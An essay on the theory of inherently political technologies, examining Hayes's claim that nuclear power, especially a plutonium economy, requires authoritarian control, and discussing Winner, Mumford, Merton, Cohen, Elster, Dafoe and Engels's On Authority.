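# Inherently political technologies and the claim that nuclear power requires authoritarian control

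## The claim that some technologies require a political order

Writers on technology and politics have long argued over whether some machines and industries can run only under a particular distribution of power. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "inherently political technologies" for systems whose adoption brings a certain pattern of power, whatever the design and whatever the society. Cotton mills, railways, ships and nuclear weapons have all served as examples, but the strongest version of the claim concerns nuclear power. Denis Hayes, a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute in Washington and a leading advocate of solar power, wrote in *Rays of Hope* (1977) that building more reactors "must lead society toward authoritarianism" and that safe reliance on them as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian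 state".

Hayes based that conclusion on a claim about human reliability. He quoted the physicist Hannes Alfvén as saying that fission is safe only if critical devices work, people in key positions follow all their instructions, and no sabotage, hijacking, riot or war affects a plant or waste store anywhere in the world. Hayes argued that societies do not meet these conditions on their own, so a nuclear society would have to enforce them. He expected widespread surveillance, police infiltration of every dissident organization, and a paramilitary force to guard each stage of the fuel supply. He accepted that governments could keep the modest precautions of the 1970s, but he thought a disaster would eventually follow and the public would then demand the severe measures. He also argued that a country that has invested much of its capital in reactors cannot abandon them, and that the people who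 manage them become a remote elite whose decisions the public cannot understand.

This argument is compatible with reactors working in a democracy. By Hayes's own count, 204 commercial reactors were part of the world's power supply by 1977, and in 1976 nuclear power generated 21 percent of Belgium's electricity and 18 percent of Sweden's. His claim depends on nuclear power being the principal source of energy and on a safety standard that tolerates almost no theft or sabotage. A critic can dispute either condition, or the step from disaster to repression, for which Hayes gave no precedent.

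In June 1977 the anarchist newspaper Fifth Estate also made this argument in *Turn on the Light and Say Goodnight* (1977), an article on nuclear technology and the state. Its epigraph is from the nuclear chemist John Gofman, who thought the real obstacle was that "we cannot envision any way to make people safe for nuclear power generation", rather than the difficulty of making nuclear power safer for people.

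### Mumford's two traditions

Winner read Hayes and the antinuclear movement as continuing an older argument. Lewis Mumford, a historian of cities and machines, had argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology, authoritarian and democratic, have existed side by side since the late Neolithic period in the Near East. He took democracy to mean that final authority rests with the whole community rather than any part of it. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. Its achievements are modest, but it recovers well from shocks because it is so widespread.

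Mumford dated the start of authoritarian technics to around the fourth millennium BC. Kings combined new inventions, astronomy and central command to assemble armies of workers and soldiers, with people as standardized, replaceable parts. These human machines could build and destroy on a scale no village could attempt, but they had weaknesses. Most of the population farmed and was largely beyond the rulers' control, a break in the chain of command stopped the whole machine, and the workers and soldiers sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had solved the problem of disobedience. He described the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers as "the pyramid builders of our own age". The modern system was so hard to resist, he argued, because it offered everyone a share of its goods on condition that they took what it provided and asked for nothing else.

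Hayes's argument descends from Mumford's through ideas more than citation (the index to Hayes's book lists Mumford only for a remark on passenger transport), and the two men claimed different things. Mumford blamed the threat to democracy on the aims of a whole system, which set out to control nature and ended by controlling people, and he insisted that no particular discovery or invention was at fault. He was warning about what might happen, not forecasting it. Hayes attached the danger to one device and wrote "must". Mumford's thesis is difficult to test, since almost any large organization can count as evidence for it, while Hayes's is at least specific to reactors.

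### Winner's two distinctions

Winner's essay is the usual starting point because he separated claims that earlier writers had treated as one. He defined "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, along with what people do within them, and then drew two distinctions.

The first concerns strength. In the strong version, the requirement claim, a technology cannot operate unless people create and maintain certain social conditions around it. Winner compared this practical, rather than logical, necessity to a car's need for wheels. He quoted the writer Jerry Mander, who held that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants must also accept a "techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them. In the weaker version, the compatibility claim, a technology strongly suits a given political order but could work without it.

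The second distinction is between internal conditions, which are relations among the people who operate the technology, and external conditions, which belong to the politics of the surrounding society. Combined with the first distinction, it gives four kinds of claim.

| | Internal conditions | External conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Friedrich Engels: a cotton mill or railway cannot run unless its workers submit to a directing authority | Hayes: nuclear power as the main energy source is safe only in a totalitarian state |
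| **Compatible** | Large factories, refineries and railroads suit central managerial hierarchy, though other arrangements might also run them | Solar energy suits a democratic, egalitarian society but does not need one |

Winner himself placed Engels and the solar advocates, and the other two entries follow from his definitions. The atom bomb, his clearest case of an inherently political artifact, belongs with Engels in the top left because it requires a rigid chain of command under any regime.

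An argument has to prove a lot to reach Hayes's cell in the table. Even if Engels was right that a railway needs obedience from its staff, nothing follows about the state, which Engels treated as a separate question. Hayes connects the plant to the society outside it through the threat of theft or sabotage. If that threat could come from anyone, then guarding the plant means watching the population. Winner suspected that there were looser connections too. He observed that Americans had long been content to think that democracy stops at the factory gates, yet a study of business executives had found them impatient with one person, one vote, and inclined to take the firm as a model for government. He conceded that such findings were far from conclusive.

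The politics of flexible technologies, by contrast, depend on how people design and arrange them. Winner's examples include two systems for automating machine tools that the historian David Noble was studying. The systems had similar components, but the choice between them mattered greatly in the struggle between managers and workers on the shop floor.

A society can adopt a flexible technology and then argue about its design, but Winner held that adopting an inherently political one settles its political effects, since no alternative design or change of social system would make a significant difference. He put nuclear power in this second group and thought its advocates "dead wrong" to believe that better reactors could cure its social effects. He allowed that nothing humans build is "required" in an absolute sense, but he expected that once the plants were running, demands to adapt society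 to them would come to seem like common sense. His example came from a version of nuclear power that uses plutonium instead of uranium as fuel, and the argument there depends on some physics and chemistry.

### Plutonium and the fuel cycle

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, which can. The most common power reactors, cooled by ordinary water, run on uranium that a separate plant has slightly enriched in uranium-235, to a level far too low for a bomb. When atoms split in the reactor, they release neutrons. Some uranium-238 atoms absorb these neutrons and soon decay into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. An ordinary power reactor therefore makes plutonium whether or not its operators want it. A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts makes some 200 to 300 kilograms a year, according to a 1977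 report by the Nuclear Energy Policy Study Group, a panel sponsored by the Ford Foundation (excerpted in Edwards 1998, *Findings on Plutonium*).

A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. Hayes gave 4 kilograms as the critical mass of a plutonium-239 sphere inside a neutron-reflecting beryllium shell, and about 2 kilograms as the official figure for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal. An amateur would need more. One large reactor's yearly output would supply 50 to 75 bombs at 4 kilograms each, and at least 25 if a clumsy design used twice as much.

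Defenders of plutonium fuel sometimes replied that power reactors produce the wrong kind of plutonium for bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long accumulates plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons and can set a bomb off too early. The US Department of Energy answered in 1997, in a passage that Edwards reprints, that even a simple bomb of reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield a kiloton or more, with a radius of destruction about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. It also acknowledged that every state with plutonium weapons had chosen to make the purer grade for them. The defenders' argument therefore has some force against the fear that governments will use power reactors for their arsenals, but much less against the fear of theft, because thieves would have to use whatever grade they could steal.

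In most countries, plutonium from reactors is hard to steal and use because it remains in the spent fuel, mixed with fission products, the fragments of split atoms, such as strontium-90 and cesium-137. These are so radioactive that nobody can approach the fuel without heavy shielding, and a thief would still need a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. The protection fades over the decades, since the main fission products lose half their radioactivity every thirty years or less. Separated plutonium has no such protection. It decays over tens of thousands of years and gives off little radiation that penetrates the skin, so a person could carry enough for a bomb in a sealed container.

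Reprocessing removes the barrier. A plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. The operator can then blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel for ordinary reactors. The more ambitious use for the plutonium was the breeder reactor, which surrounds its plutonium core with uranium-238 and, by keeping its neutrons fast, turns that uranium into more plutonium than the core consumes. Liquid sodium carries away the heat. A breeder's usefulness depends on its doubling time, the years it needs to accumulate twice the fuel it started with. Hayes put this at forty to sixty years for the designs of the day and noted that packing the fuel pins closer together shortens the doubling time but raises the risk that they swell, touch and melt.

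Planners wanted all this because they expected uranium to run short. Ramana, Schneider and von Hippel, in *The History and Status of Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, put scarce and therefore expensive uranium first among the assumptions behind the breeder. The estimates seemed to support this at the time. Hayes cited a 1975 international estimate of about 3.5 million tons of uranium outside the Communist countries at up to $60 a kilogram, with only half of that reasonably assured. Some projections had 800 reactors in the United States by the year 2000. Over their lifetimes these would need 4 million tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 3.4 million tons of uranium, nearly the whole estimated supply. Poorer ores would have helped little, since a ton of Tennessee's Chattanooga shale held less energy than a ton of coal. Breeders could make the reserves last for centuries. In 1974 they received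 roughly half a billion dollars of a US energy research budget of just under one billion, according to Resources' *A Matter of Breeding*.

Not everybody accepted that a uranium shortage would make breeders necessary. *Uranium availability and the breeder decision* examined the supposed shortage using mainly the US Atomic Energy Commission's own publications. The Ford panel saw "no compelling reason at this time" to bring plutonium into the fuel cycle, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books*. Hayes himself recorded that annual American reactor orders had fallen from 36 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, with none in the first half of 1976, and he thought the grand projections were starting to look very unlikely. With fewer reactors, the uranium would last longer and the case for breeders would be weaker.

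The Ford panel observed that the danger of terrorists making a bomb from stolen fuel would emerge only if countries recycled plutonium or adopted reactors that burn highly enriched uranium. Sabotage can threaten any reactor, but the theft of bomb material, the part of Hayes's case that most plausibly calls for watching ordinary citizens, depends on the choice of fuel. Hayes would have answered that the choice is not free, because large-scale, long-term nuclear power would make breeders "indispensable". His conclusion therefore requires that many reactors make uranium scarce, that scarcity lead to breeders, that breeders create a plutonium economy in which the material moves routinely between plants, and that this economy produce a security state in which secrecy, vetting, surveillance and emergency powers escape the usual checks of courts and legislatures. Each of these steps is open to challenge,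 and several can now be tested against decades of evidence.

What would show that a technology requires a political order, rather than being merely compatible with one? Did mills, railroads and nuclear weapons impose the kind of authority that Engels, the business historian Alfred Chandler and Winner attributed to them? Did the democracies that later separated plutonium become security states, or did they find other ways to guard it? And do democracies and dictatorships organize the same technology alike?

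These questions have spread beyond the industries where they first arose. Winner (2020) remarked in *The whale and the reactor* that political artifacts now come up in debates about algorithms, robotics and artificial intelligence. The hardest current case is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists of weights, numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Would protecting the weights from theft require the kind of state that Hayes feared? Does AI favor concentrated power even without theft? What evidence could settle either question?

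## What it means for a technology to require something

Hayes's "must" packs several claims into one word, and a critic can accept some of them while rejecting others. Written out, the argument that a technology will bring a political order with it has four premises:

1. The technology works, and works safely enough, only if somebody does a certain job.
2. Only one kind of political or social order can do that job.
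3. That order spreads beyond the people who run the technology to the society around them.
4. People will keep the technology, and they will in fact impose the order.

If all four premises are true, a society that adopts the technology ends up with the required order. For plutonium fuel, the job is to keep bomb material from thieves, and the order is a security state, which spreads because anyone might be a thief. Premise 4 is then a prediction that a country that has spent heavily on reactors will neither close them nor accept the risk of theft.

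| Claim | Premises it depends on |
|---|---|
| Requirement, internal: the technology cannot work unless its staff accept a given order | 1 and 2 |
| Requirement, external: it cannot work unless the surrounding society has that order | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Compatibility: the technology suits a given order | 1 and a weaker form of 2, that this order does the job more easily or cheaply than others; also 3 if the claim concerns the surrounding society |
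| Forecast: adopting the technology will bring the order about | 4, on top of the premises for whichever claim above the forecast builds on |

The requirement claim does not imply premise 4. A person can agree that plutonium requires a security state and conclude that a free country should not use plutonium, which is more or less what Hayes was arguing for. He therefore needed premise 4 to be false before a country committed itself to reactors and true afterwards. That position is coherent, and Winner gave a reason for it: people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it, and lose that freedom as equipment, investment and habit build up around their choice. But anyone who takes this position has to say when the commitment becomes irreversible.

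Premise 1 depends heavily on the words "safely enough". Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and most countries accept this and rely on driving licenses, speed limits and some police. A country that insisted on no road deaths would need far harsher control over drivers. Whether cars "require" such control therefore depends on the safety standard people set. Alfvén's conditions for fission, which allow no sabotage or riots anywhere, are close to a standard of zero risk, and much of Hayes's conclusion comes from that standard.

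Premise 3 needs its own mechanism. Plato, whom Winner treats as the ancestor of these arguments, argued that no reasonable person thinks sailors can run a ship democratically, and that a state is rather like a ship. This analogy may persuade someone that a state should have a captain, but it gives no reason to expect discipline on ships to cause discipline ashore. Even where there is some pressure for discipline to spread, the spread need not be automatic. Winner himself wrote that democracies must try to keep the habits of nuclear weapons management from spilling over into their politics, advice that makes sense only if they have some chance of succeeding.

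### If you want X, you must do Y

Philosophers have written about the distinction Winner draws between practical and logical necessity. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argued that to say a house ought to have heating if people are to live there is to state a necessary condition, that nobody can live in the house unless someone heats it. He called such sentences anankastic, from the Greek word for necessity. To call Y a practical necessity is to claim that, given how the world happens to be, you must do Y if you want X.

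The idea of a habitable house without heating involves no contradiction, and warm countries have plenty of such houses. Practical necessities therefore change with the place, the season and the available equipment, and also with people's goals. Winner allowed that a ship at sea may well need a single captain and an obedient crew, but a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker. A ship's requirements depend on what people want from it, so the claim that "ships require captains" is incomplete without a stated goal.

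Linguists have found these sentences surprisingly hard to analyze. Their standard example is "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train". Suppose Lila is in Jersey City and wants to go to Hoboken, which is also in New Jersey. It is still true that if she wants to go to Harlem, she has to cross a state line, although she has no reason to cross one. *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* (Condoravdi and Lauer 2016) argues that such sentences need no special theory so long as "want" refers to a preference that guides action. Phillips-Brown's *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery* replies that this solution relies on a special sense of "want", in which nobody can want two things they believe to be incompatible. In the ordinary sense, people often want incompatible things.

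Countries do too, which is why the linguists' puzzle bears on technology. A government may want plutonium fuel, open courts and unmonitored citizens. If the requirement claim is true, it cannot have all three, but the claim does not establish which it should give up. "If we want plutonium, we must have a security state" is as useful to a campaigner against plutonium as to a police minister. The minister's version sounds stronger only because it treats an existing plutonium program as settled. Philosophers use "bootstrapping" for a closely related mistake, in which someone who accepts "if you want A, you should bring about B" concludes, just from wanting A, that they should bring about B, whatever the consequences.

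Some sentences look anankastic but don't imply that one thing is a means to the other. In "If you want a drink before breakfast, you should see a doctor", the doctor is not a means of getting the drink. Condoravdi and Lauer study a wider family of such sentences, which they call near-anankastic. Claims about technology and politics can be read either way. "If a country wants plutonium, it will have a powerful security service" might be true because plutonium needs guarding. It might also be true because the governments keenest on plutonium want bombs, and such governments tend to have powerful security services already. In that case the security service comes with wanting bombs, and a country that didn't want them could handle plutonium without one.

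### Other ways to do the same job

Premise 2 is usually the weakest part of the argument. The American sociologist Robert Merton found a similar weakness in the anthropology of his day. Some anthropologists held that every lasting custom or institution is indispensable to its society. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), Merton replied that they had confused two ideas. A society may need certain functions performed to survive, but it does not follow that only one particular institution can perform them. He called the alternatives functional equivalents. In the terms used here, he accepted premise 1 in many cases but denied that premise 2 follows from it.

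An amateur theater group has one stage and five casts, all of whom want to rehearse on Thursday. To avoid clashes, each cast must have its own evening. The director can assign the evenings, or the members can vote on a timetable or draw lots. All three methods prevent clashes, so the group needs a timetable but does not need a director to set it.

However, the methods are equivalent only for that job. If the leading actor falls ill an hour before the curtain goes up, a vote may take too long, and a lottery might give the part to somebody who has never read it. A director who knows the cast can pick a replacement in a minute, but the group could also have voted for an understudy a month earlier. When the job requires speed or expert knowledge, some methods no longer work, while others still do because people can make decisions in advance. Anyone defending premise 2 has to describe the job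 in enough detail to show which arrangements fail at it, not just that the director's method works.

All three ways of making the timetable have something in common, too, which is that the casts go along with the result. If members ignored the vote or the draw whenever it suited them, two casts would collide on Thursday after all. The group may therefore truly require a decision that binds everyone, even though it does not require a boss. This matters a good deal for the political argument. Premise 2 becomes easier to defend as the description of the order becomes broader, but the conclusion then becomes less alarming. "Somebody must guard the plutonium" is hard to dispute and compatible with almost any form of government. "The police must infiltrate every dissident group" would be a grave matter if true, and it needs an argument that guards, locks, alarms and careful accounting could not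 do the same job. (Whether a binding majority vote already counts as authority is what divided Engels from the anarchists.)

But Merton also cautioned that the range of substitutes is limited, because the other parts of a society constrain what will work in it. He warned reformers that they will probably fail if they abolish an institution without replacing what it does. Imagining an alternative shows that premise 2 is not a logical truth. To refute it as a practical claim, a critic needs an alternative that people could run, and the best proof is a place where they have run it.

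### Whether a need produces what meets it

Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true of some technology. It still does not follow that the order will appear. With E for the order and F for the safe working of the technology, the requirement claim is:

F → E

The claim that a technology requires a political order means that if the technology works safely, the order is in place. The order can still be absent if the technology runs badly, kills people, or stands idle. To conclude that the order will exist, one needs some reason to believe that the need for it will bring it about.

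The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended explanations of roughly this kind in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He was trying to rescue Marx's idea that a society's economic arrangements depend on its technology, even though those arrangements also affect how fast the technology develops. According to a summary in Left Voice, a socialist news site, Cohen argued that the economic structure exists because it develops production, and that political institutions exist because they stabilize the economic structure. The summary compares this to saying that animals have lungs because lungs allow them to breathe.

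Put carelessly, this sounds as though an effect could bring about its own cause. Cohen avoided the problem with what he called a consequence law, which has the form:

(E → F) → E

In words, if conditions are such that E would bring about F, then E comes about. The inner conditional provides the explanation. It describes a disposition, the fact that E *would* have a certain effect. That fact can hold before E exists, so no cause has to work backward in time. Cohen's examples included birds, which have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier, and shoe factories, which operate on a large scale because large scale brings economies. If a railroad were an inherently political technology, the law would be that if strict hierarchy would make the railroad run safely, then it comes to have a strict hierarchy.

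Cohen's formula differs from the requirement claim because in it the order has to be sufficient for safe operation, but not necessary. Functional equivalents are therefore a problem for it too. If a director's decision, a vote and a lottery would each produce a timetable, the same reasoning predicts all three, but the group will use only one. A functional explanation can show why the group has some way of deciding, but it needs to include more to show why the group has a director.

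Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected that a beneficial effect explains nothing until someone identifies the process that leads from the benefit to the thing that produces it. In biology that process is natural selection, as when birds with heavier bones left fewer descendants. Elster thought social life seldom offers anything comparable, and he wanted Marxists to replace functional explanation with game theory, which starts from the choices of individuals. He also pointed out that a consequence law could hold by accident, because a third factor might both bring E about and make it useful. In an invented case, a war might leave a country with large centralized factories that suit military discipline, and with thousands of former officers looking for management jobs. Discipline would then appear in just those factories where it was useful, but its usefulness would not be the reason.

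Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism, though he did not deny that there must be one. Naturalists before Darwin found useful organs in animals everywhere they looked, which gave them reason to think that animals have these organs because the organs are useful. They were right, although they were wrong or ignorant about how this came about. Such explanations are justified when, across a wide and varied range of instances, the useful thing appears wherever it would be useful.

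This answer seems fair as far as it goes, but the nuclear argument could not meet its condition in 1977, when no country had run a plutonium economy long enough for anyone to see a pattern. Hayes was predicting the first instances, so support for premise 4 had to come from a mechanism. There are at least three candidates.

### Deliberate design

The simplest mechanism is that people see the need and act on it. Officials conclude that stolen plutonium could destroy a city, so they order background checks and armed guards. Elster would accept this explanation because it refers to what particular people believed and wanted. But officials impose what they *think* the technology requires, and they may be mistaken or overlook a gentler arrangement that would work just as well. Deliberate design thus supports premise 4 and gives little support to premise 2.

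People can also choose a technology to bring about a particular social order. Winner took one example from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were new and largely untested, and they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled workers could run them. McCormick wanted them to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which he meant the skilled workers who had organized the local union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. McCormick had bought the equipment to get a weak, unskilled workforce, though a visitor to the foundry during those years might well have inferred that modern molding equipment required one.

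Winner asks whether a pattern of authority is an unavoidable response to properties of the technology itself or something that a governing body or ruling class has imposed for its own purposes. Observing that the technology and the pattern of authority occur together cannot answer this question.

### Competition

Selection can operate without anyone intending the result. Winner described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onward. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, but those 600 produced substantially more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.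 William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

This is close to the process that Elster asked for: farms varied, the market rewarded one kind, and the others disappeared. It falls somewhat short of a requirement, because small growers could in principle have bought harvesters jointly or hired them from a contractor, and either would have been a functional equivalent of the big farm. The figures establish only that large farms prevailed under the market, credit and land ownership conditions in California at the time.

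Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, extended this reasoning to whole societies in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. He called the idea military–economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he responded to an old remark that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. He said that "military–economic competition" forces us through. He argues that groups can do as they like with a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage, and the others must then copy that group or lose resources to it.

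Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his account, the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and Japan largely did without firearms for some 200 years. Then, in 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years, a revolution brought in a government determined to learn everything it could from the West. Japan's choice to live without guns lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone, and the sea helped to keep them away. Dafoe takes a less dramatic case from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long had small local power stations, which arguably suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive and the country moved to a national grid.

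Competition can shape governments and firms without destroying any of them. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel so as not to learn from crashes. He thinks that governments and firms likewise anticipate defeat and adapt before it happens. This makes the mechanism more plausible in peacetime but also harder to test, because a historian who studies such a government closely will find only people's beliefs about what competition requires. Dafoe defends the larger pattern with an analogy to tides. A scientist who noticed that high water follows the Moon would have been right to insist on the connection before anyone knew about gravity. This is essentially Cohen's reply to Elster, and it has the same limit, since it works only where there is a robust pattern.

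Competition between states may push them to adopt technologies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other states, so the amount of competition in the international system affects how quickly technology spreads. This bears on the first half of premise 4, that people will keep the technology, but much less on the second half, that they will impose a particular order. Competition rewards any arrangement that does the job at an acceptable cost, and if several do, it doesn't favor the authoritarian one. A security state is also expensive, so a rival that guarded its plutonium equally well for less money would have the advantage.

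A grower with high costs loses money every season, but a country that guards plutonium badly runs a small risk of catastrophe each year and may see no sign of its mistake for decades. Selection works poorly on errors that so rarely show. Dafoe also acknowledges that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

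### Appeals to necessity

Winner's own explanation is that in societies built on large technical systems, people can answer any appeal to liberty, justice or equality with "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". It may be good for sailors to share in the command of a ship or for workers to have a say in their factory, but such reasons come to seem idealistic and irrelevant next to the need to keep the system running. Winner even said that calling a technology inherently political often amounts to saying that practical necessity has outweighed other reasons.

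Hayes claims that nuclear power really does need authoritarian control, whereas on Winner's account it may be enough that influential people believe it does and that nobody feels able to contradict them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Dotson (2015) treats such belief as part of a "governing mentality", a settled way of thinking about what can be governed and by whom that makes democratic control of technology seem undesirable or impossible. He suspects that these mentalities have practical and material roots and recommends research into how different technical arrangements affect citizens' sense of what they could change.

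If Dotson is right, belief in the requirement claim can help make its predictions come true. Managers who are sure that a plant needs strict hierarchy will impose it and never try the alternative, and their success will look like proof. The order would then accompany the technology everywhere, yet premise 2 could still be false. Deliberate design and, to a lesser extent, competition can have the same effect. So finding the order wherever the technology exists is weak evidence for a requirement, especially if the countries concerned copied one another. A single country where another order works equally well is much stronger evidence against a requirement, which is why comparisons between countries matter.

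People sometimes refuse, which is a weak point in the mechanism. Winner noted that in the 1970s disabled Americans forced the redesign of buses, buildings and sidewalks that had long shut them out of public life. In that case, reasons of justice prevailed over the convenience of existing systems. This is compatible with his claim that such reasons *tend* to lose, but he did not say how often they do, and premise 4 is true only if they nearly always lose.

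### Which kind of determinism the argument needs

Critics often dismiss claims like Hayes's as technological determinism, roughly the view that technology determines how society develops. Historians of technology have mostly rejected that view, and Dafoe recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that his own graduate department regarded it as a straw man that no one seriously held. The label covers several different ideas, however. The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three of them in an essay for the collection *Does Technology Drive History?*

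In the normative sense, a society is technologically determined when norms such as efficiency and productivity guide its decisions independently of its political and ethical values. In the nomological sense, technology causes social change in a law-like way, whatever people want. In the unintended-consequences sense, technology has effects that nobody foresaw and so nobody controlled. Bimber held that only the nomological sense should be called technological determinism. The normative account locates the cause in people's norms and practices rather than in technology, and unforeseen effects show that people lack control but not that the outcome was fixed. After examining the debate over Marx, he also concluded that a theory of history that met the nomological standard would be implausible. Even the economist Robert Heilbroner, his representative of the nomological view, had limited his thesis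 to capitalist societies and later softened it.

Premises 1 and 2 assert something law-like about only one technology, and only if people want it to work, namely that plutonium cannot be safe without this order. The requirement claim therefore does not depend on a nomological theory of history. A person could accept it and still believe that human choice governs everything else, including whether to have plutonium at all. Chandler's railroads would be another such local case. The compatibility claim requires only a tendency rather than a law.

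The idea of unintended consequences does little to support Hayes. He claimed to know what nuclear power would do to politics, but if the effects of technology are as hard to foresee as this idea implies, his forecast is as doubtful as the industry's. Dafoe's doubts about steering technology also apply to the solar advocates, who preferred one technical path to another for its political effects. Choosing on that basis requires foreseeing both paths and the further inventions each would lead to, which Dafoe considers extremely hard.

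Premise 4 depends on the normative sense of "require", or on competition strong enough to have the same effect. The law-like part of the argument leads to a choice between the technology and the liberties that the order would take away. The order follows only if people keep ranking the technology higher, either because efficiency and continuity have crowded out their other reasons or because a rival would punish them for choosing differently. A democracy that closed a reprocessing plant to protect its citizens' privacy would refute the forecast but not the requirement claim. To refute that claim, a democracy would have to run such a plant safely for a long time without giving up its citizens' privacy.

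## Authority in factories, railways and ships: Engels and his anarchist critics

Engels took up the question of whether a majority vote is a form of authority during a quarrel within the First International, a federation of workers' organizations. He and Marx sat on its General Council in London, which by the early 1870s was in open conflict with the followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. In January 1872 Engels explained the dispute to a German socialist in Milan (*Letter from Engels to Theodore Cuno*). By his account, Bakunin thought the state had created capital, so abolishing the state would end capitalism, whereas Marx and Engels expected the state to fall away once capital had gone. Bakunin also wanted the International to resemble the future society as closely as possible, with no authority in it at all. That ruled out the powers its own congress at Basel had voted to the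 General Council. Engels complained that for Bakunin even authority conferred voluntarily had to cease, simply because it was authority. He asked how a factory, a railway or a ship could operate without "one deciding will".

A congress at The Hague expelled Bakunin that September, and Engels expanded his question into an article for an Italian yearbook. According to *"On Authority" 150 Years Later*, a long anarchist critique, police arrested the editor and the manuscript disappeared, so Engels had to supply it again, and it came out in December 1873. Engels was defending an elected council that carried out a congress's resolutions, which helps explain why he wanted a concept of authority broad enough to include such a council.

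### From the cotton mill to the ship

In *On Authority*, Engels defined authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours" and added that it presupposes subordination. He argued that modern industry replaces the independent work of individuals with combined action, which needs organization. To find out whether organization is possible without authority, he supposed that the revolution his opponents wanted had already happened, so that the capitalists were gone and the workers owned the land and the machines. Any authority that remained could not then be the fault of the owners. The test is sensible because it changes the ownership and keeps the machinery the same.

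Engels's first case is a cotton-spinning mill. Cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread, and one steam engine drives the machines. The workers must therefore agree on common hours and all keep to them. Questions about materials and methods then come up constantly in every room, and somebody has to settle them. On a railway, many people must cooperate at exact times to avoid accidents, which requires "a dominant will that settles all subordinate questions". On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant and absolute obedience to one person.

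| Example | What people have to coordinate | Who may decide, according to Engels |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton mill | Common hours, then constant small questions about materials and methods | The workers together fix the hours; a delegate or, if possible, a majority vote settles the rest |
| Railway | Trains running at exact times | One delegate, or a committee that carries out the majority's resolutions |
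| Ship in danger | Immediate action to save everyone aboard | One person |

Engels had tried these examples on what he called the "most rabid anti-authoritarians". They agreed with him about the facts, but said that the workers would be giving their delegates a commission, not authority. He answered that they thought changing the name of a thing changed the thing itself. He concluded that "a certain authority, no matter how delegated", comes with large-scale production under any social system, and that its scope grows as industry grows. In his view, wanting to abolish authority in large-scale industry amounted to wanting to abolish the industry itself and go back to the spinning wheel.

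Engels also offered his opponents a compromise, which readers of the essay often overlook. If they had said only that the future society would limit authority to what the conditions of production make inevitable, he wrote, "we could understand each other". The remaining disagreement would have been about how much authority those conditions require.

### What the majority vote does to the conclusion

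In two of Engels's three examples, the mill and the railway, a vote is enough to make the decisions. Both need decisions that bind everyone, as the theater group does with its timetable, but Engels does not show that they need a boss. His conclusion applies equally to a mill under a tyrant and a mill whose spinners elect and dismiss their own overseers, and most people who worry about authority at work care about that difference.

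Winner overstates Engels's claim in his summary of the essay. He writes that workers have to subordinate themselves to the people in charge of the factory, and he leaves out the vote. Engels encouraged this reading by writing that the machinery of a big factory is "much more despotic" than small capitalists ever were, and by adapting Dante's inscription over the gate of hell to tell workers to leave all autonomy behind. That language fits his example of the ship, but his argument about the mill supports only a rule that everybody starts work at the same time.

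Another difficulty is that Engels defined authority as submission to another's will but also wrote of "the authority of the steam", which fixes the working hours, and steam has no will. *"On Authority" 150 Years Later* separates several meanings of "imposing". Rain imposes a need for shelter without involving anyone's will. A person who turns off a roommate's music does impose a will, as does the roommate who turned it on, and in this sense even declining an invitation is an act of authority. A master imposes his will on a slave in a much narrower sense, through domination and force. Engels moves between these meanings. In the broad senses, authority is everywhere and has little to do with machinery, since four people carrying a table also have to lift together. To establish authority in the narrow sense, he would have to show that a mill needs masters, which he never tries to do.

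Engels's claim about scope still holds despite this criticism. A worker who leaves the carding room at the wrong moment may idle the rooms that follow, whereas a hand spinner who starts late delays nobody. Engels seems right that machinery that ties people's work together increases the number of matters on which a group needs a single decision, though this is a claim about degree.

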